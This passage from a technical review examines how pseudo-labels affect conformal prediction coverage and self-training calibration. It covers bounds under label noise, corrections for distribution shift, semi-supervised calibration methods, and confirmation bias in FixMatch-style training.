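This may help to explain a more favourable finding in *Calibrating Without Labels*. Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025) argue that pseudo-labels can reliably set conformal thresholds when a model moves to a new kind of data that has no labels. Across more than 100 such shifts, they report coverage comparable to that of calibration with true labels. This result is consistent with the bounds if the non-empty sets nearly always contain the true label. That condition cannot be checked from the pseudo-labels, and in the two-label examples coverage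 falls by about 20 percentage points. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore adds a safety margin to the threshold.

### Why ordinary label noise is less harmful

People also mislabel data, but their mistakes usually push coverage in the opposite direction. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this on 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority label about 5% of the time, and measured how often the prediction sets contained the majority label. Coverage rose from the 90% target to about 93%, and the sets became larger.

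Under this result, coverage is safe if the noise spreads out the scores so that the threshold from noisy labels tends to be at least as high as the one from clean labels. Random mistakes have this effect because the model usually gives a random wrong label a low probability, and therefore a high score.

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by supposing that 5% of the calibration labels are random errors, all with scores above the threshold. The 90% of points below the threshold then all have correct labels, so the threshold lies above 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the clean scores. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% random flips, Einbinder and colleagues found coverage of around 94% for a classifier with access to the true probabilities of the noisy labels. Coverage rose less with human labels, perhaps because people tend to err on ambiguous images, where the model also gives the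 wrong label a relatively high probability.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage stays at or above the target under random flips for certain scores and classifiers. With the APS score, the proof only requires the classifier to rank the labels in the order of their noisy probabilities. With one minus the probability as the score, it requires the classifier to estimate those probabilities exactly and the share of flips to be at most (1 − 1/K)², where K is the number of classes.

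Coverage did fall, however, when their simulated noise relabelled the rarest class as the most frequent one. The training labels contained the same noise, so the model had probably learned to give the frequent label a high probability on inputs from the rare class, which would have given the wrong labels low scores. Einbinder and colleagues note that this kind of noise is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may label rare abnormal cases as normal.

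More generally, they prove that for any noise that changes the labels, some score function makes coverage lower than it would be with clean labels. With enough noise, the loss of coverage can be arbitrarily bad. They regard such cases as pathological and unlikely without a malicious attacker. The journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), again treats adversarial noise as the case that needs a correction.

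A model that labels its own calibration set gives every input the label with the lowest score. No other labelling of the same inputs could produce a lower threshold, so the effect is the same as if an adversary had chosen the labels to minimize it. Labels drawn at random would give larger prediction sets and at least as much coverage.

Little can therefore be inferred about the damage from the share of wrong labels, or even from the pattern of confusion between classes. In another of Einbinder and colleagues' simulations, coverage still rose when the noise followed the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. If such noise labels a random 10% of cats as dogs, the model recognises most of those cats as cats. The model's own errors affect only the cats that look like dogs to it, and "dog" has a low score on those pictures.

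### The general account

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a formula that covers both cases. They compute a separate threshold for each class k from the calibration points that carry the label k, whether or not the label is correct. For any t, let

Δₖ(t) is the share of inputs truly in class k whose score for k is at most t, minus the share of inputs labelled k whose score for k is at most t.

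If the data points are independent draws from one distribution, coverage for inputs truly in class k is at least 1 − α plus the average of Δₖ at the threshold. Without ties, coverage exceeds this value by at most 1/(nₖ + 1), where nₖ is the number of calibration points labelled k. The theorem makes no assumption about how the wrong labels arise, so it also applies to labels assigned by a fixed model.

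Suppose there are 100 foxes in a large collection of pictures. The model labels 70 of them "fox" and the other 30 "dog" with high confidence, and it labels no other animal "fox". With α = 0.1, the threshold for "fox" admits 90% of the pictures with that label, or 63 foxes. It admits none of the 30 foxes labelled "dog". Coverage for foxes is therefore 63%, and Δ is 0.63 − 0.90 = −0.27.

For a class that the model assigns too often, Δ can be positive. If the model labels all 80 cats "cat", and also 20 dogs on which it is less confident, the threshold admits 90 of these 100 pictures, including every cat, so coverage for cats is 100%. With separate thresholds, a gain in coverage for classes the model assigns too often can therefore hide a loss for classes it assigns too rarely.

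Sesia and colleagues then assume, as is common in work on label noise, that the noisy label does not depend on the input once the true label is fixed. They prove that if the model also tends to give label k a lower score on true members of class k than on members of any other class, then Δₖ is never negative and coverage meets the target.

Most useful classifiers plausibly satisfy the condition on the scores, but pseudo-labels violate the assumption that the noise is independent, because the model computes them from the input. With random noise, the dogs labelled "fox" are ordinary dogs whose high scores for "fox" push the threshold up. When the model assigns the labels, it mislabels the dogs that most resemble foxes. A correction that assumes independence would treat these errors as random noise and could lower a threshold that is already too low.

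Outliers in the calibration data can also push coverage up or down. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) assume that each calibration point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. Coverage stays at or above the target if the contaminating scores tend to be larger than the clean ones, but it can fall as low as 1 − α − ε if they tend to be smaller.

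The worst case has the same form as the lower bound for pseudo-labels, with ε in place of β, but a pseudo-labelled calibration set does not satisfy the mixture assumption. Its correctly labelled points are not a random sample of the population, because they include only inputs where the model's top label is right. A clean random sample would also include inputs where it is wrong, paired with their true labels. The union bound does not need the mixture assumption.

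### Keeping only the confident labels

Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels, a common practice in self-training, makes calibration worse. In the earlier example of a two-label classifier with evenly spread confidence, suppose the team calibrates only on inputs with confidence above 0.9. The pseudo-labels it keeps are right 95% of the time, compared with 75% before. However, all their scores are below 0.1, so the threshold drops from 0.45 to 0.09. About 82% of new inputs then receive an empty set, and coverage falls from 70% to 17%.

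Wang analyses removing suspicious points in general and describes it as conditioning rather than purification. The remaining points come from a new distribution, and the conformal guarantee applies to test points from that distribution. Removal can distort the threshold even if every label is correct, whenever the rule for keeping a point is related to its nonconformity score. A confidence cutoff is an extreme case because the top-label score is one minus the confidence.

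If the team applies the same cutoff to new inputs and predicts only for those that pass, the two bounds hold again, with β as the error rate among the inputs it keeps. In the example this rate is 5%, so the lower bound is 85%, and actual coverage is about 86%. However, four inputs in five receive no prediction.

### The error rate in the bound

The lower bound depends on β, the error rate on new inputs. A team that measures β on the training data will get a figure that is too low. Suppose a network has memorised its 1,000 labelled images and is wrong on 12% of new ones. Its training error is zero, so with α = 0.05 the team would calculate a lower bound of 95% on coverage, when the correct bound is 83%.

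Self-training can lead to the same mistake. After training on pseudo-labels, a model may agree with 99% of them, but this agreement measures how well it has learned its predecessor's answers, including the wrong ones. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the new model's error rate on the pool is still about 10%, not 1%.

A sound estimate of the model's error rate requires true labels on fresh inputs from the population that will receive the predictions. With 200 such labels and an error rate of 12%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. But a team with 200 fresh labels could calibrate on them directly, and 19 are enough for a finite threshold at 95% coverage. The bound is therefore most useful when a team has no labelled data of its own but knows the model's accuracy, for example from a supplier's published test result. The team must then assume that the supplier measured accuracy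 on similar inputs and that none of those inputs were in the training data.

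## Corrections for pseudo-labelled calibration

Teams often use pseudo-labels when their inputs have changed since they last collected true labels. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanner has labelled images from the old machine (the source) and unlabelled images from the new one (the target). Source and target images are not exchangeable, so a threshold set with the source labels has no coverage guarantee on the target. If the threshold is set with pseudo-labels on the target images instead, coverage can fall below the intended level by as much as the model's error rate on those images.

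Every correction that doesn't use target labels needs an assumption about how the source labels relate to the target, because two target distributions can have the same inputs but different labels. A method that uses only the inputs returns the same prediction sets for both, so it can guarantee coverage for both only if its sets are large enough to include the labels of each.

### A bound from the source loss and the size of the shift

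In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta assume that the classes keep their proportions and that the inputs within each class move only a limited distance. These assumptions suit changes such as extra camera noise, which alter an image but not what it shows. Weighting the source points by likelihood ratio generally does not restore coverage here, because it assumes that the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

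Their nonconformity score is the negative of the margin, which is a label's logit minus the largest logit of any other label. Only the top label has a positive margin, so all the pseudo-label scores are negative, and so is any finite threshold computed from them. Prediction sets can therefore contain only the top label, and coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the target, however many classes there are.

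Their lower bound is

coverage on the target ≥ 1 − α − L − cW.

- L is the average ramp loss on labelled source data. The ramp loss of an input is 1 if the true label's margin is zero or less, 0 if it is at least 1, and 1 minus the margin in between.
- c is the most that a margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs.
- W is the size of the shift, measured as the average distance that inputs must move to turn each class's source distribution into its target distribution.

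The proof starts from the earlier lower bound, 1 − α − β, where β is now the error rate on the target. β can be far from the source error rate, because a tiny movement can change the top label of an input near a decision boundary. The proof therefore uses the ramp loss, which equals 1 wherever the model is wrong, so its average is at least the error rate. Moving an input by a distance d changes the ramp loss by at most cd. Its average on the target is therefore at most L + cW, and so is β.

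With α = 0.1, L = 0.08, c = 2 and W = 0.05, the bound is 72%. If the shift W doubles, the bound falls to 62%. A team can measure L on held-out source data and bound c from the network's weights. It cannot measure W without target labels, because W compares the distributions class by class. Siahkali and colleagues treat the size of the shift as known in advance, which is reasonable when physical limits constrain the disturbance.

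The bound is also loose. In one of the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, pseudo-labels gave 42% coverage, but the bound was only 17%, even with the ramp loss measured directly on labelled target images.

### Adding slack to the threshold

Since pseudo-labels make the threshold too low, one remedy is to add a constant τ to it. The new prediction set misses the true label only if the top label's score exceeds the old threshold, which has probability at most α, or if the true label's score exceeds the top label's by more than τ. With the negative margin as the score, the second event requires the true label's logit to be more than τ/2 below the top label's.

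The hinge loss limits how often this happens. It equals 1 minus the true label's margin, or zero if that is negative, so it keeps growing as the model becomes more badly wrong. Let H be its average on the target. Whenever the true label trails by more than τ/2, the hinge loss is above 1 + τ/2, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most H/(1 + τ/2). Therefore

coverage on the target ≥ 1 − α − H/(1 + τ/2).

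More slack brings the bound closer to the target of 1 − α but makes the prediction sets larger. If H is 0.6, reducing the last term to 0.05 requires a slack of 22. A logit difference of 22 means the model assigns one label more than three billion times the probability of the other, so sets with that much slack would exclude almost no labels.

Choosing a smaller slack requires knowing more about the model's errors on the target. Siahkali and colleagues estimated H from true target labels in their experiment, and coverage improved as the sets grew. They present this only as an illustration, and a team with those labels could calibrate on them directly.

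### Random labels for uncertain inputs

The paper's main proposal replaces some pseudo-labels with random ones. It measures the model's uncertainty about an input by the entropy of its probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one label has probability 1 and largest when all labels are equally likely.

1. Pick an entropy cutoff u. Keep the model's top label for inputs with entropy up to u, and give every other input a label drawn uniformly from all the classes.
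2. Label the source inputs by this rule, compute the threshold, and measure its coverage on a separate set of source points with true labels.
3. Repeat for a grid of cutoffs and keep the largest one that gives a coverage of at least 1 − α.
4. Apply the same rule with this cutoff to the target inputs, and compute the final threshold from their labels.

The high scores of the random labels offset the low scores of the pseudo-labels. The method can also adapt to the shift. If the target inputs make the model less certain, more of them exceed the cutoff and receive random labels, so the threshold rises.

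Coverage is at least as high as with pseudo-labels alone, but it is not guaranteed to reach 1 − α. The cutoff works on the source by construction, but if the model makes new, confident errors on the target, those inputs keep their wrong pseudo-labels and the threshold stays too low.

Siahkali and colleagues tested the method with a target coverage of 80% on images altered by noise and random changes in contrast, brightness and position. On CIFAR-100 at a shift strength of 0.3, calibrating on source labels gave 75% coverage, and calibrating on pseudo-labels gave 42%, just below the model's accuracy of about 46%. The tuned scheme reached 93% coverage with an average of 15.2 labels per set. Calibrating on true target labels gave 80% coverage with 5.8 labels per set, so overshooting the target by 13 percentage points made the sets more than twice as large.

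The scheme enlarges prediction sets more when there are more classes, because a random label out of 1,000 usually ranks far below the top one. On corrupted versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the tuned scheme covered 99% of true labels against a target of 90%, but its sets contained 508 labels on average, compared with 145 for calibration with true target labels.

### Scaling by entropy

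Entropy can also be used to adjust a threshold computed from source labels. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that on datasets where a model's average entropy was higher, the average probability it gave the true label was lower. Their method therefore enlarges the prediction sets when entropy is higher.

1. Calibrate on labelled source data to find the lowest probability with which a label may enter a prediction set.
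2. Compute the entropy of the model's output on every target input, and let h be the (1 − α)-quantile of these values.
3. Divide the probability cutoff by h, or by h² for a stronger correction. If h is below 1, leave the cutoff as it is.

If the source cutoff is 0.3 and h is 2, the set includes every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.15 under linear scaling, or at least 0.075 under quadratic scaling.

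The method relies on entropy rising with the shift by about the right amount, and Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that it has no statistical guarantee. The limit of 1 is also arbitrary, because entropy depends on the base of the logarithm and the number of classes. With natural logarithms, entropy is at most 0.69 for two classes, so the correction never applies. For ten classes the maximum is 2.3, so even quadratic scaling divides the cutoff by at most 5.3.

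A second version also updates the model on the target inputs, taking gradient steps that lower the entropy of its predictions. This is close to self-training, since it makes the model more confident without any true labels. The updates also tend to reduce h, which reduces the amount of scaling.

With a 90% coverage target and quadratic scaling, the results depended heavily on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, coverage of the true labels rose from 81% with source calibration to 91%. On ImageNet-R, it rose from 50% to 72%, or to 80% when the model was also updating. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers, it rose from 3% to 27%, or to 30% with updating.

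Kasa and colleagues also let image corruptions change over time and compared their label-free method with others that receive the true label after every prediction. During gradual changes, the updating version of their method averaged 88% coverage with 22 labels per set. Most of the methods with feedback reached 90%, but with at least 101 labels per set. The methods that reached 90% had much steadier coverage, falling 5 to 7 percentage points short of the target in their worst stretch of 128 images, compared with about 20 points for the label-free method.

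### The threshold as the missing quantity

Siahkali and colleagues also ran quadratic entropy scaling on their own data. The table shows coverage for a target of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten classes.

| Data and shift strength | Source labels | Pseudo-labels | Random labels where uncertain | Entropy scaling | True target labels |
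|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% (0.73) | 78% (0.80) | 90% (0.97) | 99% (2.01) | 80% (0.81) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% (0.41) | 33% (0.80) | 53% (2.27) | 62% (3.11) | 80% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% (0.91) | 70% (0.79) | 90% (1.46) | 77% (0.95) | 80% (1.02) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% (0.83) | 29% (0.79) | 78% (4.84) | 39% (1.24) | 80% (5.06) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% (4.52) | 42% (0.80) | 93% (15.23) | 95% (17.30) | 80% (5.76) |
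| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% (5.01) | 26% (0.81) | 86% (24.56) | 84% (20.47) | 80% (17.05) |

Neither correction is reliably better. Under the heavy shift on CIFAR-10, entropy scaling falls far short of the target coverage, while random labels nearly reach it. On MNIST, entropy scaling has higher coverage than random labels, but both fail under the heavy shift. Without a correction, pseudo-labels improve on source labels only on MNIST.

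The results on pseudo-labels appear to conflict with those of Angelman and colleagues, who found that pseudo-labels worked well, and better than importance weighting. The error rate β could explain the difference. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.02, the two bounds put coverage between 88% and about 90%, so pseudo-labels are almost as good as true ones. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.54, as on CIFAR-100 at strength 0.3, coverage is at least 26% but cannot exceed the model's accuracy of 46%.

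The table shows both patterns. On MNIST under the mild shift, pseudo-labels come within two percentage points of true labels, while on CIFAR-100 they fall short by nearly 40. Accuracy may not fully explain this difference, because coverage can exceed accuracy with a score such as APS. In either case, a team cannot tell from a favourable average over many shifts whether its own shift is mild.

The methods differ less than their set sizes suggest. Two methods that use the same score produce identical sets at the same threshold, regardless of how they chose it. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the random-label scheme to exactly 80% coverage, its average set size was within 0.01 of that obtained with true target labels. The correct threshold is a single number that the target inputs do not supply, and even a few true labels can help to estimate it.

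### Adding a few true labels

Nine true target labels are enough to give a finite threshold at 90% coverage, but with so few, the long-run coverage varies widely from one calibration set to the next.

*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this variation by adding unlabelled points to the calibration set. Its method, SemiCP, uses the labelled points to estimate how much the top label's score understates the true label's.

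1. For each labelled point, compute the true-label score S and the top-label score T. The difference S − T is zero if the model is right.
2. For each unlabelled point, compute the top-label score and find the labelled point whose top-label score is closest to it.
3. Add that labelled point's difference S − T to the unlabelled point's score.
4. Combine the n true scores with the N corrected ones and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + N + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.

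Suppose an unlabelled picture has a top-label score of 0.43. The nearest labelled picture has a top-label score of 0.45, but its top label is wrong and its true label scores 0.60. The unlabelled picture's corrected score is 0.43 + (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.58. If the model had been right on the labelled picture, the score would have stayed at 0.43.

The method assumes that all points are drawn independently from one distribution, so after a shift the labelled points must come from the target distribution. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage falls short by at most N/(n + N) times the difference between the share of corrected scores below the threshold and the share of true scores below it. Under further regularity conditions, this difference shrinks as the number of labelled points grows.

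SemiCP was evaluated by its coverage gap, the average distance between coverage and its target over many runs. On CIFAR-10, with 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled points, SemiCP cut this gap by 77% and made the prediction sets 5.7% smaller. With ten labelled points, the gap fell from 6.4 to 1.1 percentage points. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, where the average gap across ten models fell from 3.3 to 2.1 percentage points with 50 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled points.

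SemiCP narrows the coverage gap without guaranteeing coverage. Its results are steadier than those of split conformal prediction, but its coverage may be systematically too low. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the corrections for all 4,000 unlabelled points come from the same 20 labelled points, so adding unlabelled data cannot remove errors in those corrections. A model that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 labelled points. Every correction is then zero, and SemiCP leaves the unlabelled scores uncorrected, as plain pseudo-labelling does.

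### Estimating the miss rate

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labelled differences to correct an average. It estimates the average from the model's predictions on many unlabelled points, then adds the model's mean error on a few labelled ones. Zhou and colleagues note that Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2025) apply the idea to risk control, which limits an expected loss such as the probability that a prediction set misses the true label.

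For a threshold t, the corrected estimate of this miss rate is

(1/N) Σⱼ 1{T̃ⱼ > t} + (1/n) Σᵢ (1{Sᵢ > t} − 1{Tᵢ > t}).

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. T̃ⱼ is the top-label score of an unlabelled point, and Sᵢ and Tᵢ are the true-label and top-label scores of a labelled one. The first sum would be the miss rate if every pseudo-label were correct. The second adds the share of labelled points whose sets contain the top label but not the true one. If the model trained on none of these points and they all come from the target distribution, the two top-label terms cancel on average, leaving the true miss rate P(S > t).

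Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled target images. At a threshold t, 4% of the unlabelled images have a top-label score above t, and 14 of the labelled images have prediction sets that contain a wrong top label but not the true label. The first term is 4% and the correction is 14/200, or 7%, so the estimated miss rate is 11%. The estimated coverage is therefore 89%, compared with 96% using pseudo-labels alone.

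The standard error of this estimate is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from the 200 labels alone. Achieving the same reduction with labels alone would take about 100 more. To turn the estimate into a guarantee, the team needs an upper confidence limit on the miss rate. It can then choose the lowest threshold for which this limit is at most α at that threshold and all higher ones.

The unlabelled data may not help at all if the model is too inaccurate. If the score is the negative margin and accuracy is below 1 − α, the correct threshold is positive, while all the top-label scores are negative. Both sums of 1{T > t} are then zero at that threshold, and only the labelled points contribute to the estimate. The team can replace 1{T > t} in both sums with the total probability that the model gives to labels outside the set. Any such guess at whether the true label is outside the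 set leaves the estimate correct on average, as long as the team computes it the same way for labelled and unlabelled points, and a better guess reduces the variance.

### When the model trained on the labelled points

The correction fails if the 200 labelled images were also training data. If the network has memorised their labels, none of their prediction sets misses the true label, so the second sum is zero. The estimated miss rate goes back to 4%, although the rate on new images is still 11%.

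Zrnic and Candès's cross-prediction fixes this with out-of-fold scoring. The team trains five models, each leaving out a different fold of 40 labelled images. For each model, it computes the first sum on the unlabelled images and the correction on the held-out fold, then averages the five estimates. As before, no stage of a model's training can use the labels from its held-out fold.

The average is over five models, each trained on 160 labels, so a final model trained on all 200 may have a slightly different miss rate. The team can avoid this mismatch by choosing one of the five at random for each new image, because the miss rate of that procedure is exactly the average the team has estimated.

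In self-training, the unlabelled images may also be training data. If the model has memorised their pseudo-labels, their top-label scores are close to zero and the first sum drops from 4% to zero. The held-out labelled images still have a top-label miss rate of 4% and a true miss rate of 11%, so the correction remains 7% and the estimate is 7% instead of 11%. To prevent this, the team can keep some unlabelled images out of the pool and use only those for the first sum.

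## Confirmation bias and overconfidence

The coverage bounds treated the model's error rate β as fixed, but self-training changes the model, and confirmation bias can entrench its errors. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define this bias as a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, and add that the resulting model tends to resist new changes.

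A model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. This is distinct from confirmation bias and often occurs even in networks trained only on true labels. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 can reduce overconfidence, but the model still repeats every wrong pseudo-label it has learned.

When a team selects easy examples, the resulting rise in pseudo-label accuracy can be mistaken for learning. If the team keeps only pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.95, perhaps 98% of them are correct, compared with 90% across the pool. This difference exists before the model trains on any of them, because it comes entirely from the choice of images.

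Networks also overfit to human annotators' mistakes, but these usually contradict the model's predictions. If the model gives an annotator's wrong label a probability of 0.05, the training loss, −log p, is 3.0, so a team can look for mistakes among the examples with high loss. A wrong pseudo-label with a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, so this search would miss it. The annotator's labels also stay the same between rounds, whereas the model produces new pseudo-labels from what it has just learned.

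### The gradient of a hard pseudo-label

Suppose a model gives a picture of a fox the probabilities 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "cat". A hard pseudo-label treats "dog" as certain. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each logit is the label's probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for the pseudo-label and 0 for the others:

- "dog": 0.7 − 1 = −0.3
- "fox": 0.2 − 0 = +0.2
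- "cat": 0.1 − 0 = +0.1

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "dog" goes up and the logit for "fox" goes down. One step of size 1 applied directly to the logits raises the probability of "dog" from 0.70 to 0.79 and lowers that of "fox" from 0.20 to 0.14. With the true label, the gradient on "dog" would have been +0.7, so its logit would have gone down.

If the picture had shown a dog, the gradient on "dog" would also have been −0.3, because the calculation does not use the true label. Suppose the model's confidence was calibrated, so that 70 of every 100 such pictures show dogs. If training raises its confidence on all 100 to nearly 1 without changing any top labels, accuracy stays at 70% and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows to almost 30 percentage points.

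This push comes from rounding 0.7 up to 1. If the targets were the model's current probabilities, every gradient would be zero. Drawing the label at random from those probabilities also gives a zero gradient on average, which matters for language models that train on their own samples.

*Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) compares hard pseudo-labels with an older technique that directly minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. Both make predictions more confident, but entropy has almost no gradient when the model is undecided. With two labels and a confidence of 0.55, the gradient on the top logit is −0.05 for entropy and −0.45 for a hard pseudo-label. Hard pseudo-labels therefore have their largest gradients early in training, when the model is least sure and many of its guesses are wrong.

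### What a confidence cut-off lets in

FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, uses a confidence cut-off to limit this damage. It makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted. If the model's confidence in its top label for the slightly altered version exceeds the cut-off, often 0.95, that label becomes the pseudo-label for the distorted version.

In the earlier pool of 50,000 images, 5,000 pseudo-labels were wrong. A confidence cut-off of 0.95 might keep 35,000 labels, of which 700 are wrong. This removes most of the errors, but the 700 that remain are the ones in which the model is most confident. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 would remove more errors but still leave the most confident ones.

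On the slightly altered image, confidence above 0.95 would limit the gradient to at most 0.05 in size. The distorted version can produce a much larger gradient, such as −0.6 when the model gives the pseudo-label a probability of 0.4. Training can also raise confidence on similar images, so a wrong label with confidence 0.93 may later pass the cut-off.

Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, observed this pattern on CIFAR-100 with 400 labelled images. They tracked FixMatch and UDA, a related method that sharpens its soft pseudo-labels towards the top label. Both learned well at first, but later their confidence kept rising while the accepted pseudo-labels became less accurate and test accuracy fell.

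### Experiments with image classifiers

Arazo and colleagues tested self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 labelled images, treating the other training images as unlabelled. They first trained a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then used its predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels, updating them after every epoch. These labels were soft, but an extra loss term penalised high entropy, which still favoured confident predictions.

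The experiment compared two remedies. One, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 60% of a "dog" picture and 40% of a "cat" picture has the target 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". The other puts at least 16 labelled images into every batch of 100. Without this minimum, a batch contains only about one labelled image when 500 images in the dataset are labelled.

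| Validation error on CIFAR-10 | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained only on the labelled images had a test error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison with plain self-training is rough because this network also had stronger regularisation, but self-training appears to have increased the error with 500 labels and reduced it with 4,000.

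How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a Wide ResNet still had an error of 29.5%. Adding light dropout (switching off random units during training) and random colour changes reduced the error to 10.9%.

Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about the images it got wrong rose sharply during plain self-training, and that mixup reduced this certainty. The rise fits confirmation bias, but some of it could be a selection effect. If training corrects the uncertain errors first, the average certainty of the remaining errors goes up even if the network becomes no more certain about any of them.

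Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*, tracked calibration over several rounds of self-training on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images in ten classes and about 100,000 unlabelled ones. In each round, they retrained the models with 10,000 more pseudo-labelled images, chosen because the predictions for them had low entropy. In some runs they trained three networks separately, and in others they used the average of all three networks' predictions to supply the pseudo-labels.

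| Model | Accuracy, start → round 3 | Calibration error, start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 72.2% → 74.1% | 13.4 → 16.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 alone | 67.2% → 73.7% | 5.0 → 9.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 alone | 63.7% → 70.4% | 11.4 → 16.8 |
| Average of three, each trained on a random subset | 70.5% → 78.9% | −1.3 → 5.1 |

Accuracy and calibration error both rose in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that calibration error increased in every round, but there were exceptions, such as EfficientNet's fall from 11.4 to 9.4 in the last round. They measure the overall gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so overconfidence on some predictions can cancel out underconfidence on others. They define the gap as accuracy minus confidence, which means positive values should indicate underconfidence, but they discuss the results as overconfidence and may have reversed the sign.

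Confirmation bias may not be the only cause of the increase. The unlabelled images include objects from outside the ten classes, for which no pseudo-label can be right. Training on these images teaches the model to be overconfident, even if it makes no mistakes on the ten known classes.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Multi-Head Co-Training*, tried to stop a classifier from learning its own errors. Their network has three classifiers that share most of their layers, and each trains on a pseudo-label only if the other two agree on it. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, FixMatch had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.6 percentage points, and the three-classifier network's was lower. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduced FixMatch's ECE to 5.3, compared with 2.8 for the three classifiers.

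The raw FixMatch figure, an ECE of 15.6, should be treated with caution. Chen and colleagues report a mean confidence of 78.8% and an accuracy of 74.9%, a gap of about four points. The ECE can exceed that gap by so much only if the network was clearly underconfident on some images, which does not fit their description of it as overconfident.

Calibration has also been proposed as a measure of confirmation bias, but it can improve while the errors the network has learned remain. Adjusting the temperature removed two thirds of FixMatch's expected calibration error (ECE) without changing any top label.

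Mishra and colleagues examined the logits to find the source of the overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, three methods that use pseudo-labels were more accurate but less well calibrated than a network trained only on the labelled images. In one STL-10 example, the largest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 with supervised training to about 12.5 with pseudo-labels.

One remedy limits the model's confidence by adding a penalty whenever the top logit exceeds another by more than a fixed margin. With 100 classes, for instance, confidence cannot exceed about 97% if the top logit is at most 8 above each of the others. The penalty applies only where the model gives both versions of an image the same top label.

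Across three methods and three datasets, with two label counts per dataset, the penalty reduced ECE in all 18 combinations and the error rate in 16. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, FixMatch's ECE fell from 27.8 to 21.6 percentage points, and that of FreeMatch, a later method, fell from 18.3 to 14.9.

Higher accuracy explains much of the fall in ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The penalty raised FixMatch's accuracy from 68.7% to 72.4%, so its mean confidence would have fallen only from about 96.5% to 94%.

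### What later methods changed

FixMatch uses a single fixed confidence cut-off to select pseudo-labels. According to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), FlexMatch then introduced cut-offs that adapt to each class, and FreeMatch introduced self-adjusting ones. The paper also tests whether a model can learn to correct its pseudo-labels. Correction alone did not help a method with adaptive selection and sometimes made it worse. The best results came from combining correction with a score for how useful each example is.

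Other work changed the criteria for judging pseudo-labels. *CoVar* (2026) argues that better calibration still reduces reliability to a single number. A confidence of 0.7 leaves 0.3 of the probability, which may all fall on one other label or be spread over many. CoVar uses this distinction when selecting pseudo-labels.

*CW-BASS v2* (2026), a method for labelling each pixel of an image, adapts its cut-off to the estimated error rate of the pseudo-labels. It estimates this rate on held-out labelled images because, as with β, training data would give too low a figure. One experiment held out only about nine images. These contain many pixels, but pixels from the same image are not independent, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent pixels.

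### How a cut-off biases a regression

A confidence cut-off can cause errors even if nobody retrains the model. In *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, Kurbucz (2026) studies what happens when researchers use pseudo-labels as data in a regression.

Let G be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A researcher wants to know the difference τ that membership makes to an outcome Y, such as income. G is known only for a small labelled sample, but a classifier gives everyone else a calibrated probability p that G = 1. The researcher uses a label in place of G, set to 1 if p is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise.

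Kurbucz proves that the estimate then converges to κτ instead of τ, where

κ = E[a_hard · a_soft] / E[a_hard²].

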